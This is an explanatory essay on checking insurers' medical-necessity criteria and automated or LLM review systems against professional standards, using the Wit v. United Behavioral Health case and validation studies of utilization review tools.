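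For example, in an insurance dispute over whether a policy's coverage of "landscaping" included installing an in-ground trampoline, an American judge, Kevin Newsom, asked ChatGPT about the word's ordinary meaning. It answered that a trampoline could be part of landscaping and gave a tidy explanation, but the answer did not cover the rival readings the parties were disputing. Other prompts produced the opposite answer. A judge who relies on dictionaries and policy arguments has to give reasons for preferring one meaning, and a higher court can reject those reasons.

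A yes-or-no answer about whether something is "necessary" can hide disagreement over the term. Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite research on the US tax agency's automated assistant, which asks taxpayers yes-or-no questions such as whether an expense was "necessary". A taxpayer with an unusual case may answer as best they can, rely on the result, and learn only later that courts disagree on the question. That taxpayer needed to know the case was borderline. The models in the study by He and colleagues also had to answer yes or no, with a confidence score but no option to call the case undecidable. A payer should at least let its model return "undetermined", as a well-designed set of hand-written rules can.

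A model's early interpretations can also become permanent. If a payer uses a model's readings of "unsafe home" to label old requests and then trains the next model on those labels, the payer will judge new requests by an interpretation that nobody chose.

Consistency still matters because patients with the same illness and contract should get the same decision, and clinicians need to know what a payer will accept. Payers adopted written criteria partly for this reason. If a patient is denied coverage because a model happens to interpret a word narrowly that day, the word's contested meaning does not help the patient.

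The two positions conflict less if the payer settles the criterion's meaning before asking models to apply it consistently. People with authority over the criterion should decide whether an unsafe home is a medical reason, and they can record and defend their answer. Disagreement between models is useful evidence that a decision is missing, but it has no benefit once the decision is made. He and colleagues' methods are good at enforcing a chosen reading but should not be used to choose one.

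Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a content-moderation system in which, roughly, a model judges each case against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the case to the people who write the policy, who may find that the text needs changing. A payer could do the same with five paraphrases of its residential criterion. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also suggest, more speculatively, that a model could compare a new case with decided examples and explain which it resembles most, much as a judge reasons from precedent. For a payer, the examples could come from a rating panel, but they would need to include some patients near the boundary.

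### Value judgements in clinical answers

Even with a clear criterion, a model may weigh the patient's interests against the payer's in a way that nobody specified. Changing the role in the prompt can be enough to change the result. In *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the case of a short child whose doctor was considering growth hormone. Given the same clinical facts, it supported the treatment when prompted to act as the child's specialist and opposed it when prompted to act for the insurer. A line such as "You are a utilisation reviewer for a health plan" can therefore work as an instruction about whose side to take, even if it was meant only as background.

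Models can also respond to facts that should make no difference. *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 1,000 emergency department cases, half real and half synthetic. Each case was repeated with different descriptions of the patient's income, race, housing and other characteristics, while the clinical details stayed the same. The models recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI significantly more often for patients described as having high incomes. For those described as having low or middle incomes, they more often recommended basic tests or none. The models may have learned this from records of who gets scanned, which would make it another version of the problem with using cost as a proxy. A payer can reduce the risk by removing such details before the request reaches the model, except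 where they are part of the criterion, as housing is in the residential case.

The wording of the question can also affect the model's answer. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) found in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* that most of the models they tested tended to answer "no" to moral dilemmas however they were phrased. A model with that bias could answer "no" both to "Should the plan cover this bed?" and to "Should the plan refuse this bed?". The dilemmas were not coverage requests, and newer models may behave differently, but a payer can check its own system by asking the question both ways.

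If the prompt leaves out part of the criterion, the model may fill the gap with what it learned in training. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* offers indirect evidence. Its three models wrote requests without seeing the insurers' grounds for denial, and they differed most in how well they guessed those grounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote letters with perfect scores in 44 of the 45 scenarios, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 39 and GPT-4o in 32. Knowing what insurers usually demand helps a model write a request, but it could lead a model judging one to apply a common industry condition, such as failing a cheaper treatment first, that the patient's contract does not contain. The prompt should therefore include the full criterion, with its edition and exceptions, and ask the model to quote the clause behind each finding.

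A payer can also measure the trade-off a model is making. It adds to one written case a stated probability that the patient needs the bed, then raises that probability in steps from 10% to 90% to see where the recommendation changes. By the formula given earlier, a model that starts approving at 60% behaves as if a wasted bed were one and a half times as bad as a wrong refusal. If patients and premium payers had negotiated a threshold of 20%, the model would be applying a much stricter standard than the one they chose.

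## Comparing written criteria with professional standards

Software can follow a payer's criterion exactly and still refuse care that most clinicians would recommend, because the criterion may be too strict. Before the software handles any requests, the payer can check for this by comparing the criterion clause by clause with a professional standard. Insurers call this comparison a crosswalk.

### Making a crosswalk

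1. Fix the reference standard and its date. A payer that refused a request in 2012 should answer to the edition that clinicians were using in 2012, not to a later one.
2. Split both texts into clauses that someone could test on a patient. "Care should support recovery" is not testable, but "the patient has relapsed after outpatient treatment" is. Separate the clauses that decide coverage from those that only give advice, and record whether a patient must meet all of them or any one.
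3. Pair the clauses and mark the payer's version as equivalent, stricter, looser or absent, with both texts quoted beside the mark. To justify "stricter", describe a patient who would qualify under the reference standard but not under the payer's text. If nobody can think of one, the difference is probably only in the wording.
4. Look for a pattern. Scattered differences in both directions suggest ordinary drafting. If nearly all of them make approval harder, the criteria have a divergence, meaning a systematic difference from professional consensus.

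"Absent" needs a note on whether the omission makes the payer's criteria looser or stricter than the professional standard. Criteria are looser if they omit a test the profession requires and stricter if they omit a ground on which the profession would approve care.

The effect of a clause depends on how it combines with the others, so comparing written criteria with a professional standard one clause at a time is not enough. Suppose a policy has eight mandatory tests and patients have a 90% chance of passing each one, independently of the others. Only about 43% of patients would pass all eight (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43), although no single test looks harsh. A generous clause elsewhere in the policy doesn't help a patient who has failed a mandatory test.

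### The ASAM Criteria as the reference standard

The ASAM Criteria are the obvious reference standard for addiction treatment. *Wit et al v. UnitedHealthcare Insurance Company et al* (Spero, 2019), a federal court ruling on one insurer's guidelines, found them to be the most widely accepted criteria for assessing addiction patients and matching them to a level of care. One of the experts who said so had co-written the Criteria, but the insurer's own doctors agreed with him.

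The edition that ASAM published in 2013 asks clinicians to assess six dimensions:

- intoxication and withdrawal;
- physical health;
- mental health;
- readiness to change;
- the risk of relapse or continued use;
- the patient's home and surroundings.

Clinicians rate each dimension separately and then consider them together, so a low risk in one can offset a high risk in another. The result points to a level of care from 0.5 (early intervention) to 4 (hospital care). Residential treatment is level 3, which has four sublevels. Level 3.1 provides at least five hours of therapy a week, and level 3.3 is slower-paced for people with cognitive limitations. Level 3.5 is more intensive but, like levels 3.1 and 3.3, does not need a doctor on site. Level 3.7 has round-the-clock medical monitoring.

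A crosswalk has to preserve how ASAM combines its six dimensions. If a payer copied all six but required a severe problem in every one, it would use ASAM's vocabulary but reject many patients whom ASAM's method would place in residential care. Some of ASAM's own rules do set requirements in every dimension, however. An adult must meet the specifications in all six to qualify for level 3.1, while an adolescent needs to meet them in only two.

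### The residential case, clause by clause

The crosswalk below compares an invented version of the payer's policy with the principles behind the ASAM Criteria and shows how each clause affects the adult in the running example.

| Payer's clause | ASAM's approach | Mark | Effect on this patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient does not need a hospital | The same | Equivalent | Passes |
| An unsafe home counts in favour of residential care | Home and surroundings are one of the six dimensions | Equivalent | Passes |
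| Depression counts only if outpatient staff could not manage it safely | Treatment should be effective for depression as well as addiction | Stricter | Gets no credit for the depression |
| The patient must already have tried intensive outpatient treatment | Clinicians weigh the risk of relapse with the other dimensions | Stricter | Fails |
| Patients leaving a hospital get seven days without review | Every placement follows an assessment | Looser | Does not apply |
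| No clause | When it is unclear which level is right, choose the higher | Absent | Loses the benefit of the doubt |

The clause on depression shows why the third step requires an example patient. The payer sends patients to outpatient care if their depression can be "safely managed" there. That test is easier to meet than "effectively treated", so it makes a bed harder to get. Someone whose depression outpatient staff could contain but not improve would qualify for a bed under ASAM's approach but not under the payer's.

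The payer's generosity towards patients leaving a hospital does not offset its mandatory trial of outpatient care, because that requirement affects different patients. But the crosswalk does not prove that this patient should get a bed, since the ASAM Criteria would not guarantee one.

### The findings in *Wit*

United Behavioral Health (UBH), part of UnitedHealth Group, manages mental health and addiction benefits for employers' health plans. In May 2013 it refused to cover Natasha Wit's residential treatment and rejected her family's appeal the same day. Corinna Klein's psychiatrist prescribed two or three therapy sessions a week, but UBH agreed to cover one. Wit, Klein and others sued under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, which requires those who run a plan to act loyally and carefully in its members' interests.

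The plaintiffs argued only that UBH's guidelines were stricter than the generally accepted standards of care that members' plans referred to. They did not ask the court to decide whether any particular patient should have received benefits. This approach let a single trial cover tens of thousands of refusals between 2011 and 2017, but it was also why the plaintiffs later lost their main remedy.

Experts for both sides accepted the same reference standards: the ASAM Criteria, LOCUS for adult mental health care, two related tools for children, and Medicare's benefit manual. After a ten-day trial, Spero identified eight accepted standards and ruled that the guidelines were pervasively stricter than those standards.

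| Accepted standard | How UBH's guidelines differed |
|---|---|
| Treat the underlying condition as well as current symptoms | They concentrated on acute symptoms and crises |
| Treat co-occurring conditions together and consider them when choosing the level of care | They asked only whether staff could manage them safely |
| Use the least intensive level that is safe and effective, and move patients down only if the lower level should work just as well | They moved patients down when this was safe, even if the lower level was likely to work less well |
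| When the right level is unclear, choose the higher one | They favoured the lower one |
| Provide care that maintains functioning or prevents deterioration | They excluded it |
| Base the length of treatment on the patient's needs | No separate finding |
| Consider the particular needs of children and adolescents | They had no criteria for them |
| Assess many aspects of the patient together | They imposed mandatory prerequisites |

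The guidelines also departed from professional standards in two other ways. From 2014, they let UBH end coverage because a patient lacked motivation, without first requiring any attempt to motivate them. They also defined "custodial" care, which plans exclude, so broadly that it could include skilled treatment.

The fourth standard resembles the rule that divided the imaginary voters earlier, "when in doubt, choose the higher level of care". The court had good evidence that the profession accepts it. LOCUS and its counterpart for children both tell clinicians to err toward the higher level, and the ASAM Criteria do the same in some situations. Research had also found that patients placed at too low a level did worse, and two of UBH's own doctors had written that no research showed harm from placing patients too high. But a lack of research showing harm is weaker evidence than research showing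 safety, and none of this establishes how much other members should pay to avoid a mistake.

### Reading the clauses as written

The UBH employee in charge of the guidelines testified that the company had borrowed its test for improvement from Medicare's manual. Comparing a text with its source is especially informative because someone chose to make each change. The marks below are based on Spero's findings on the 2015 edition.

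| Medicare's manual | UBH's guidelines | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment should improve the patient's "condition" | It should improve "presenting problems within a reasonable period of time" | Stricter |
| For chronic patients, "maintenance of a functional level" can count as improvement | No such sentence | Absent, which makes the guidelines stricter |
| No such sentence | Improvement means "reduction or control of the acute symptoms" | Stricter |
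| The test is met if the patient's condition would deteriorate without treatment | Reviewers look for evidence that "signs and symptoms will deteriorate" | Stricter |

These changes would affect, for example, a patient with long-standing depression who is stable because of weekly therapy. Under Medicare's text, the likelihood of relapse without therapy is a reason to continue it. Under UBH's text, the therapy produces no "improvement" because the patient has no acute symptoms to reduce.

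UBH's witnesses often defended the guidelines by giving the words a milder meaning. The 2011 edition sometimes required "clear and compelling evidence" that a patient needed to stay at the same level of care. UBH's outside expert testified that this meant "reasonably likely", then conceded that the literal words set an "impossible metric". He said that any good practitioner would consult the professional standards directly. The court found no evidence that UBH's reviewers could ignore the guidelines and do this. Software would give them even less room to do so. Anyone making a crosswalk for an automated system should therefore use the literal meaning of the criteria, not the reading a sensible doctor might supply.

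Comparing keywords would also have missed some of the problem. In 2014 UBH added the phrase "why now", which it defined as the acute changes that led to a patient's admission, and made these changes a condition of coverage. It deleted the phrase in 2017, after the court allowed the case to proceed as a class action. But the new edition still required the "factors leading to admission" to call for the proposed level of care, and the court found that this preserved the emphasis on crises.

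All eight differences made approval harder. If they were unrelated and equally likely to go either way, the chance of that would be 1 in 256. That figure overstates the case against UBH, because many of the differences stemmed from its emphasis on acute symptoms, and the plaintiffs chose strict clauses to challenge. A neutral comparison would have covered every clause. The court rejected parts of the plaintiffs' case. For example, it found the 2011–2013 rules on motivation consistent with accepted standards.

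Neither of the usual quality checks had revealed that UBH's guidelines were too strict. UBH audited how consistently reviewers applied them, and the results met its 90% target every year from 2011 to 2016. Two national organisations accredited the guidelines, but they examined how UBH had developed them and did not assess their content. UBH also paid outside clinicians $150 each for comments, but it asked them whether the guidelines were "easy to use", not whether they matched accepted standards.

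### Evidence of financial influence

A crosswalk can show that criteria are too strict, but explaining why requires other evidence. For that, Spero relied on UBH's internal records. The head of the company's "Affordability Department" and a finance representative sat on the committee that approved the guidelines, and other members received monthly spending reports. A 2014 presentation described continued reviews of patients' care as a way to mitigate the effect of the federal parity law, which had removed limits on days and visits.

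UBH considered adopting the ASAM Criteria in 2012, 2013, 2014 and 2016, and its addiction specialists recommended doing so each time. A senior doctor who took part in the discussions testified that he never heard a clinical objection. But the company would not proceed without a "green light" from its finance department, which refused because it could not estimate the effect on spending. One of UBH's regional medical directors had warned in 2012 that the ASAM Criteria "usually will result in more authorization".

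UBH made decisions about other treatments in a similar way. In 2016 the chief executive overruled a committee that had voted to broaden coverage of an autism therapy, and told staff to be more mindful of the "business implications". When UBH considered covering magnetic stimulation for depression, it estimated the cost at $9,000–$14,000 per patient. A committee then proposed covering it only where employers rather than UBH paid the claims. A company lawyer advised that UBH could not make that distinction.

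UBH's witnesses replied that the committee rarely discussed money and that its finance representative seldom attended. The court was unpersuaded because the other members already knew the financial consequences of their decisions. It also inferred financial influence partly from how strict the guidelines were. That inference is weaker, because a sincere belief in short treatment could also produce strict guidelines. The records about the ASAM Criteria are more direct evidence, since they show that clinicians recommended the standard and the finance department blocked it.

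### Two crosswalks of the same guidelines

In 2013 UBH hired Jerry Shulman, a co-editor of the ASAM Criteria, to compare them with its guidelines. Shulman found UBH's rules for continuing treatment stricter than the ASAM Criteria and proposed that UBH also cover patients who were still making progress on their original problems, or who had developed new problems that only the current level of care could treat safely.

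Shulman also found no criteria for residential treatment below level 3.7. He called a UBH doctor, who told him, incorrectly, that UBH did not cover those levels. His crosswalk therefore described levels 3.1, 3.3 and 3.5 as "not an Optum member benefit" (Optum was another name for the business). He also suggested retitling two guidelines to show that they applied only to level 3.7.

Connecticut had meanwhile begun to require insurers to use the ASAM Criteria or show regulators that their own criteria were consistent with ASAM's. In crosswalks it gave the state in 2013 and 2015, UBH wrote that its admission criteria for residential rehabilitation included those for all three lower levels. The court found that UBH knew from Shulman's report that this was false.

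The missing criteria affected patients like the one in the running example. Someone who needed a safe place to live and regular therapy, but not medical monitoring, could qualify for level 3.1 or 3.5 under the ASAM Criteria. UBH would have judged the request by rules that suited level 3.7 and emphasized imminent danger.

A regulator cannot detect such a misstatement if a crosswalk contains only the insurer's conclusions. The regulator should ask for the exact clause behind every rating of "equivalent" and for a description of a patient who would qualify under it. UBH would have had to identify a clause under which someone could be approved for level 3.1, and Shulman had already looked for one and found none.

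### The appeals and the 2026 order

In November 2020 the trial court ordered UBH to reprocess nearly 67,000 claims and, for ten years, to use only criteria from nonprofit specialty associations (American Hospital Association, 2020). It also appointed a special master to oversee compliance.

UBH appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A three-judge panel reversed the decision in March 2022, then replaced its opinion in January 2023 and again that August. The final opinion in *David Wit v. United Behavioral Health* (Anello, 2023) made four main points.

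- The plans required care to meet accepted standards before UBH would cover it, but they did not promise to cover all care that met those standards.
- The trial court should not have ordered UBH to reprocess every class member's claim. Some patients may have lost under clauses that nobody had challenged, or for reasons unrelated to the guidelines.
- The trial court was entitled to conclude that UBH had abused its discretion, because the challenged clauses did not accurately reflect accepted standards.
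- The findings about financial influence could stand, except where they depended on a mistaken reading of the plans. UBH had not appealed the ruling that it broke state laws on criteria.

In January 2024, UBH asked the Ninth Circuit to make the trial court follow the earlier rulings, and the Ninth Circuit did so that September, according to the Kennedy Forum, which supported the patients. In August 2025, the trial court ruled partly for each side, according to Mondaq's *Class Achieves Partial Victory in United Mental Health Claims Battle*. After the appeal, the patients could no longer claim that UBH had failed to follow the terms of the plans, but they could still claim that it had acted disloyally and carelessly in adopting the guidelines, as Wille explained in *United Behavioral Health Patients’ Coverage Fight Not Dead Yet*. Reprocessing was no longer a possible remedy.

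On February 3, 2026, the *Amended Remedies Order* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California replaced the 2020 order. The new order declares that UBH's misconduct was "willful and systematic" and imposes two obligations.

1. UBH may never again use the guidelines at issue to apply the accepted-standards requirement in a plan governed by ERISA. It may reuse limited passages that accurately reflect those standards, and it may use the old wording to apply other plan terms.
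2. For five years, any criteria that UBH adopts to apply that requirement must accurately reflect accepted standards, as the court set them out in 2019, and comply with state law.

The order's first obligation, the ban on the old guidelines, is permanent. The Kennedy Forum understates it by calling the order a five-year extension of the court's injunction. The order does not reopen any patient's claim, appoint a special master or require UBH to use a nonprofit association's criteria.

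In June 2026, the patients' lawyers requested up to $33 million in fees and expenses. This is the most recent event listed in Law360's *Wit et al v. UnitedHealthcare Insurance Company et al*. Neither that list nor The Kennedy Forum's timeline records an appeal against the 2026 order, but neither is a complete court docket.

### When a plan covers less than clinicians recommend

UBH's best argument was that an employer may buy a plan that covers less than clinicians would recommend. ERISA does not require employers to offer any particular benefits. Anello notes that some plans may exclude services that continue beyond the time needed for diagnosis, evidence-based treatment or crisis intervention to be effective, and that some may require the least costly alternative. On this view, a crosswalk with the ASAM Criteria compares a plan with a standard that its terms do not include.

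The argument explains why UBH did not have to reprocess all the claims, but it does not justify the guidelines. Care that an employer excludes from its plan can still be clinically sound, and UBH presented the guidelines as a statement of accepted standards. It also used the same guidelines for as many as 3,000 plans without adapting them to each plan's terms.

Suppose 100 patients request treatment, and 80 of the requests meet accepted standards. The plan's other terms exclude 20 of those 80, so the payer owes coverage to 60 patients. But under the payer's guidelines, only 50 of those 80 requests count as meeting accepted standards. The plan's other terms exclude 10 of those 50, so the payer approves 40 requests.

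The guidelines wrongly rejected 30 requests on clinical grounds. The plan's other terms would have ruled out ten of those requests anyway, which is why the appeals court would not allow every claim to be reopened. The other 20 patients lost coverage their plan promised. Identifying those patients would require examining each case, which the plaintiffs had given up so they could sue as a group.

A payer can avoid confusing the two kinds of refusal by adding a column to its crosswalk that lists the contract term authorising each stricter clause. In the residential case, the payer might cite a price comparison in the contract to justify preferring outpatient care. It would then have to show that outpatient care was likely to work as well, and tell the patient that price was part of the reason. If it cannot cite a term requiring patients to try intensive outpatient treatment first, the payer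 has added that condition itself.

The contract column needs checking too. UBH said it had taken its definition of custodial care from members' plans. Spero found that 25 class members in a sample had plans with the three-part definition UBH adopted in 2015, but that none of those plans contained UBH's narrow definitions of "active treatment" and "improvement", which made many more services count as custodial. Some plans mentioned UBH's guidelines by name, but the court held that this did not make the guidelines part of the contract, because UBH could rewrite them without the employer's approval.

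### What a crosswalk can miss

Even when written criteria match the required standard exactly, staff may apply different ones. For addiction treatment in Texas, state law required insurers to apply criteria from the state's insurance department. UBH's internal tool for selecting guidelines included this requirement throughout the period, and three witnesses testified that staff complied. But UBH's records listed numerous refusals under its own guidelines, and according to a 2015 email, its Houston office had been using them. A crosswalk based on the tool's instructions would not have revealed the problem. The same error can occur in software if someone configures it to load the wrong criteria.

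Sometimes the full text of the criteria is unavailable or does not exist. The plaintiffs in *Wit* obtained every edition of UBH's guidelines for the trial, but a patient may be able to see only one page of a commercial criteria set. A model trained on past decisions is even harder to compare with professional standards. If a payer trained one on refusals made under UBH's old guidelines, the model could learn their emphasis on crises without containing any of their text.

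The reference standard may also be disputed. Both sides in *Wit* accepted the same sources, but surgeons and a rating panel can publish conflicting guidelines for the same operation. A payer's criteria could then appear strict by one guideline and lenient by the other. Running the crosswalk against each guideline would at least show which clauses are stricter than both. Where the standards conflict, the payer should record which it followed and why, instead of marking its choice "equivalent".

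Standards also change. The 2026 order ties UBH's criteria until February 2031 to standards that the court identified in 2019 from older documents. Most of them are general enough to accommodate new research. If a trial found that intensive outpatient treatment worked as well as a residential stay for some patients, the rule to use the least intensive effective level would already favour outpatient treatment for them. New research could more easily undermine the instruction to choose the higher level when in doubt, because that instruction rests partly on the absence of research showing that too much care does harm.

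## Testing decisions on cases that experts have judged

Before an automated system handles any requests, a payer can ask a panel of clinicians to judge a set of cases and then test the system on the same cases. This can show how the system will apply a clause to a real patient, which a crosswalk cannot. The test also works for a model that has no written clauses.

### Building the test

1. Collect the cases. Draw most of them from real requests, including ones the payer refused, so that common kinds of patient appear often. Then add hard ones: patients close to a threshold, patients with several illnesses, incomplete forms, and the kinds of patient whose doctors have stopped asking because they expect a refusal.
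2. Decide what counts as passing before anyone sees a result.
3. Have an independent panel rate the cases, leaving cost aside as RAND panels do. The panellists should see the patient's full record but not the system's answer or the payer's original decision.
4. Sort the cases into appropriate, inappropriate and uncertain.
5. Run the system and record its clinical finding before it applies any exclusions or price comparisons. Otherwise a refusal that the contract allows will look like a clinical mistake.
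6. Count the errors in each direction, and look at the uncertain cases separately.

A Canadian study of emergency care followed most of this design. *Validating the Emergency Department Avoidability Classification (EDAC)* (Strum, Mondoux and colleagues, 2024) tested a tool that sorts past emergency visits into avoidable, potentially avoidable and not avoidable, depending on whether primary care could have handled them. The researchers drew 160 visits in nearly equal numbers from the three classes. Ten emergency physicians then judged the charts, two to each visit, without knowing the tool's criteria or how it had classified any visit. The researchers had decided beforehand to treat the physicians' judgments as a standard only if agreement between physicians reached a kappa of 0.6.

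It reached 0.69 overall, but only 0.25 on the potentially avoidable visits, compared with 0.84 on the other two classes together. A test that leaves out the hard cases will therefore make both the experts and the tool look better than they are, and it is easy to leave them out by accident. *Appropriateness of acute admissions and last in-patient day* (Hammond, Phillips and colleagues, 2009) excluded three of 119 hospital admissions because the panel could not decide whether they were appropriate. That did little harm in a study of how many admissions were unnecessary, but a payer testing software needs to know what the software does with such patients.

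Language models can help write hard cases if physicians check them. For *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) had a model draft clinical dilemmas from published cases. One physician approved, edited or rejected each draft, and a second approved or rejected it without knowing the first one's verdict. The physicians rejected 60 of 110 drafts and edited about half of the 50 they kept.

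### Two systems with the same score

Suppose a panel rates 200 requests appropriate and 80 inappropriate, and a payer tests two systems on them.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate requests approved | 170 | 190 |
| Appropriate requests denied | 30 | 10 |
| Inappropriate requests approved | 10 | 30 |
| Inappropriate requests denied | 70 | 50 |
| Agreement with the panel | 240 of 280 (86%) | 240 of 280 (86%) |
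| Kappa | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Both systems agree with the panel equally often, but A denies 15% of the appropriate requests, while B denies 5%.

Kappa does not reveal this either. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement that chance would produce, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

The panel approved 200 of the 280 requests and System A approved 180, so by chance both would approve a request with probability (200/280) × (180/280) ≈ 0.459 and both would refuse it with probability (80/280) × (100/280) ≈ 0.102. Chance agreement is therefore *p*ₑ ≈ 0.561, and κ ≈ (0.857 − 0.561) / 0.439 ≈ 0.67. System B approves more requests than System A, and the panel approved most requests, so chance accounts for more of System B's agreement (0.622) and its kappa is lower. A payer choosing by kappa would pick System A, which wrongly denies more people.

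Kappa also stays the same after swapping the panel's decisions with the system's, even though the swap turns every wrong denial into a wrong approval and vice versa. It therefore cannot show which of the two errors the system makes more often.

Kappa also depends on the mix of cases. Test sets usually contain a higher share of inappropriate requests than a payer receives, because otherwise there would be too few to study. If 90% of real requests were appropriate and each system kept the same error rates, A's kappa would fall to 0.47 and B's to 0.56, reversing their order.

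The payer should therefore report the two error rates separately and weight each by how bad that error is. On these 280 cases, B does less harm than A if a wrong denial is worse than a wrong approval. If a wrong denial is four times as bad, the ratio used earlier for the residential bed, A's weighted errors total 30 × 4 + 10 = 130 and B's total 10 × 4 + 30 = 70.

The rates are estimates. With 200 appropriate cases, A's true rate of wrong denials is probably between 10% and 20%, and B's between 2% and 8%. For a subgroup such as adolescents, with perhaps 20 cases in the test, one error changes the rate by five percentage points.

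Suppose the test also includes 60 requests that the panel rated uncertain. A denies 48, approves six and sends six to a clinician, while B denies 12, approves 18 and sends 30. These decisions can't be marked right or wrong, but they show that A usually denies requests when the experts are uncertain. If the payer had dropped the uncertain cases or forced the panel to vote yes or no on them, it would have missed this pattern or counted it as ordinary error.

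### Changing one fact at a time

Error rates show how often a system's decisions differ from the panel's, but not which facts the system relies on. To find out, the payer can write pairs of cases that differ in one fact and compare the system's decisions. The adult in the running example has relapsed twice and lives with someone who uses drugs. Encodings A and B would treat variations on that case as follows.

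| Change to the patient | Encoding A | Encoding B |
|---|---|---|
| None | Met | Not met |
| No depression | Met | Not met |
| Stable home | Met | Not met |
| One relapse instead of two | Met | Not met |
| Stable home and one relapse | Not met | Not met |
| One of the two relapses followed intensive outpatient care | Met | Met |

The second row reveals the missing test for depression without anyone having to read the code. By themselves, the next two rows wrongly suggest that Encoding A ignores both the home and the second relapse. In fact, either one is enough for approval, and the patient has both. The payer needs a starting case near the boundary, such as a patient with a stable home and one relapse, so that adding drug use at home or a second relapse changes Encoding A's answer.

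The panel should rate the altered cases too, since a change in the system's answer is a fault only if the clinicians would not have changed theirs. Some facts, such as a patient's income, should never affect the answer. Omar and colleagues used the same method in their study of emergency patients, described earlier, when they varied a patient's income and kept the symptoms the same.

### How older review tools compared with physicians

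Researchers compared written criteria with physicians' judgement long before insurers had AI. *Reliability and Validity of Utilization Review Criteria* (Strumwasser, Paranjpe and colleagues, 1990) reports a Michigan study that tested three tools on the charts of 119 medical patients from 21 hospitals. Two nurses applied each tool to every chart, and the researchers compared the results with the judgement of a physician panel. InterQual's criteria, then called ISD (for intensity of service, severity of illness and discharge screens), and a checklist called the Appropriateness Evaluation Protocol (AEP) were moderately valid. The third tool had low validity, and the researchers advised against using it. They also concluded that nobody should deny payment based on a tool without a physician's confirmation.

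*How valid are utilization review tools in assessing appropriate use* (Kalant, Berlinguet and colleagues, 2000) reports a similar test on 75 consecutive patients in a Montreal coronary care unit. Trained reviewers applied three tools to each day in hospital: the 1997 ISD criteria, the AEP, and the Managed Care Appropriateness Protocol (MCAP), which is derived from the AEP. Three cardiologists judged the same days from summaries, first separately and then together. The physician who wrote the summaries did not know the tools' results.

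The cardiologists considered 67% of the days after admission appropriate. One can use that figure and the published error rates to calculate how each tool would classify 100 such days (rounded).

| Tool | Appropriate days rejected, of 67 | Inappropriate days passed, of 33 | Agreement with the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISD (InterQual) | 29 | 2 | 69% |
| MCAP | 9 | 22 | 69% |
| AEP | 5 | 23 | 71% |

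Like the invented Systems A and B, these tools agreed with the panel about equally often but made opposite errors. ISD had the highest kappa, 0.45 across all days against about 0.25 for the other two, although it rejected by far the most days that the cardiologists thought necessary. The AEP may have been so lenient because it passes a day if any one item on its list applies.

The study was small, and one patient's days in hospital resemble one another, so the evidence is weaker than the number of days suggests. Some of the days ISD rejected may also have been ones when the patient could have managed with less intensive care but had nowhere else to get it.

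Kalant and colleagues doubted that confirmation by a physician would fix the tools. In the studies they reviewed, the average kappa between individual physicians was only 0.29, so a single physician's review would bring back the inconsistency the tools were meant to remove. They thought a panel would do better. But a physician who reviews only the cases a tool has rejected can reverse wrong denials and cannot add new ones, so the Michigan advice still protects patients, though unevenly.

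InterQual did worse in psychiatry. *Validity of utilization management criteria for psychiatry* (1997) compared four criteria sets with the consensus of a panel of expert psychiatrists on 70 inpatients at Veterans Affairs hospitals. The sets differed little on whether patients should have been admitted. But on each of the four later days the researchers checked, InterQual's 1993 criteria either approved fewer than 30% of the stays that the panel found appropriate or rejected fewer than 30% of those it found inappropriate. MCAP scored at least 73% on both measures every day.

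Comparing these studies requires checking how each defines its terms. The psychiatric study uses "sensitivity" for the share of appropriate care that the criteria approve, while the Montreal study uses it for the share of inappropriate care that they reject. A tool with high sensitivity could therefore be generous under the first definition but strict under the second.

Local experts can improve a tool by adapting it. In Shanghai, 20 specialists removed five items from the AEP. *Reliability and Validity of the Chinese Version Appropriateness Evaluation Protocol* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2015) tested the adapted tool on 350 admissions for heart attacks and hip replacements. Two physicians who had not seen the tool judged the same admissions, and their judgments matched its ratings on 90.9% of them, with a kappa of 0.68. But agreement was only 57.9% among the admissions that the tool, the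 physicians or both rated inappropriate. The published rates imply that the tool rejected 20 admissions the physicians thought appropriate and passed 12 they thought inappropriate.

All of these studies treat physicians' judgement as correct. An alternative is to see what happens to the patients. *Determining level of care appropriateness in the patient journey* (Poulos, Magee and colleagues, 2011) followed 82 patients who moved from an Australian hospital to rehabilitation.

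| Who judged the patient ready to move | Average days after referral | Patients who later became unstable |
|---|---|---|
| InterQual (2006 edition) | 1.3 | 9 (11%) |
| Hospital team | 1.4 | 23 (28%) |
| Rehabilitation team | 4.0 | 7 (9%) |

InterQual did nearly as well as the rehabilitation team and reached its decisions much sooner. But the researchers also used InterQual to decide who counted as unstable, which gave it an advantage. The rehabilitation team had an advantage too, because it cleared patients later, which left them less time in hospital to get worse.

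### Whether current commercial criteria have passed such a test

No published study appears to compare a current edition of InterQual or MCG with a blinded panel, patient by patient. The older results cannot replace such a study, because a tool that once agreed with experts may no longer do so after revisions to its text and changes in medical practice, as Poulos and Eagar pointed out in 2007. Even at the time of the Montreal study, the systematic review *Measuring appropriate use of acute beds* (2000) found that researchers had adequately tested few such tools.

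The nearest recent test judged the criteria against length of stay instead of a panel's decisions. In *The Accuracy of InterQual Criteria in Determining the Observation Versus Inpatient Status*, Chang, Hollander and colleagues (2020) applied InterQual's 2018 criteria to 2,361 people aged 60 or over who had fainted or nearly fainted, to see whether the criteria predicted a stay of more than two midnights. That is roughly the point at which Medicare presumes that inpatient admission was necessary. The criteria classed 61% of the longer-staying patients as inpatients and 48% of the others as needing only observation. A coin toss would have classed about 50% of each group correctly. The 2009 criteria did no worse overall, at 58% and 55% respectively.

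This result shows that InterQual predicts length of stay poorly, but not how often it would refuse care that clinicians think necessary. A patient may stay a third night only because a scan was late. Chang and colleagues also cite a small study of gastrointestinal bleeding that comes closer to measuring this. More than half of the patients whom InterQual would have sent home later needed further care or had complications, such as a transfusion, surgery or a move to intensive care.

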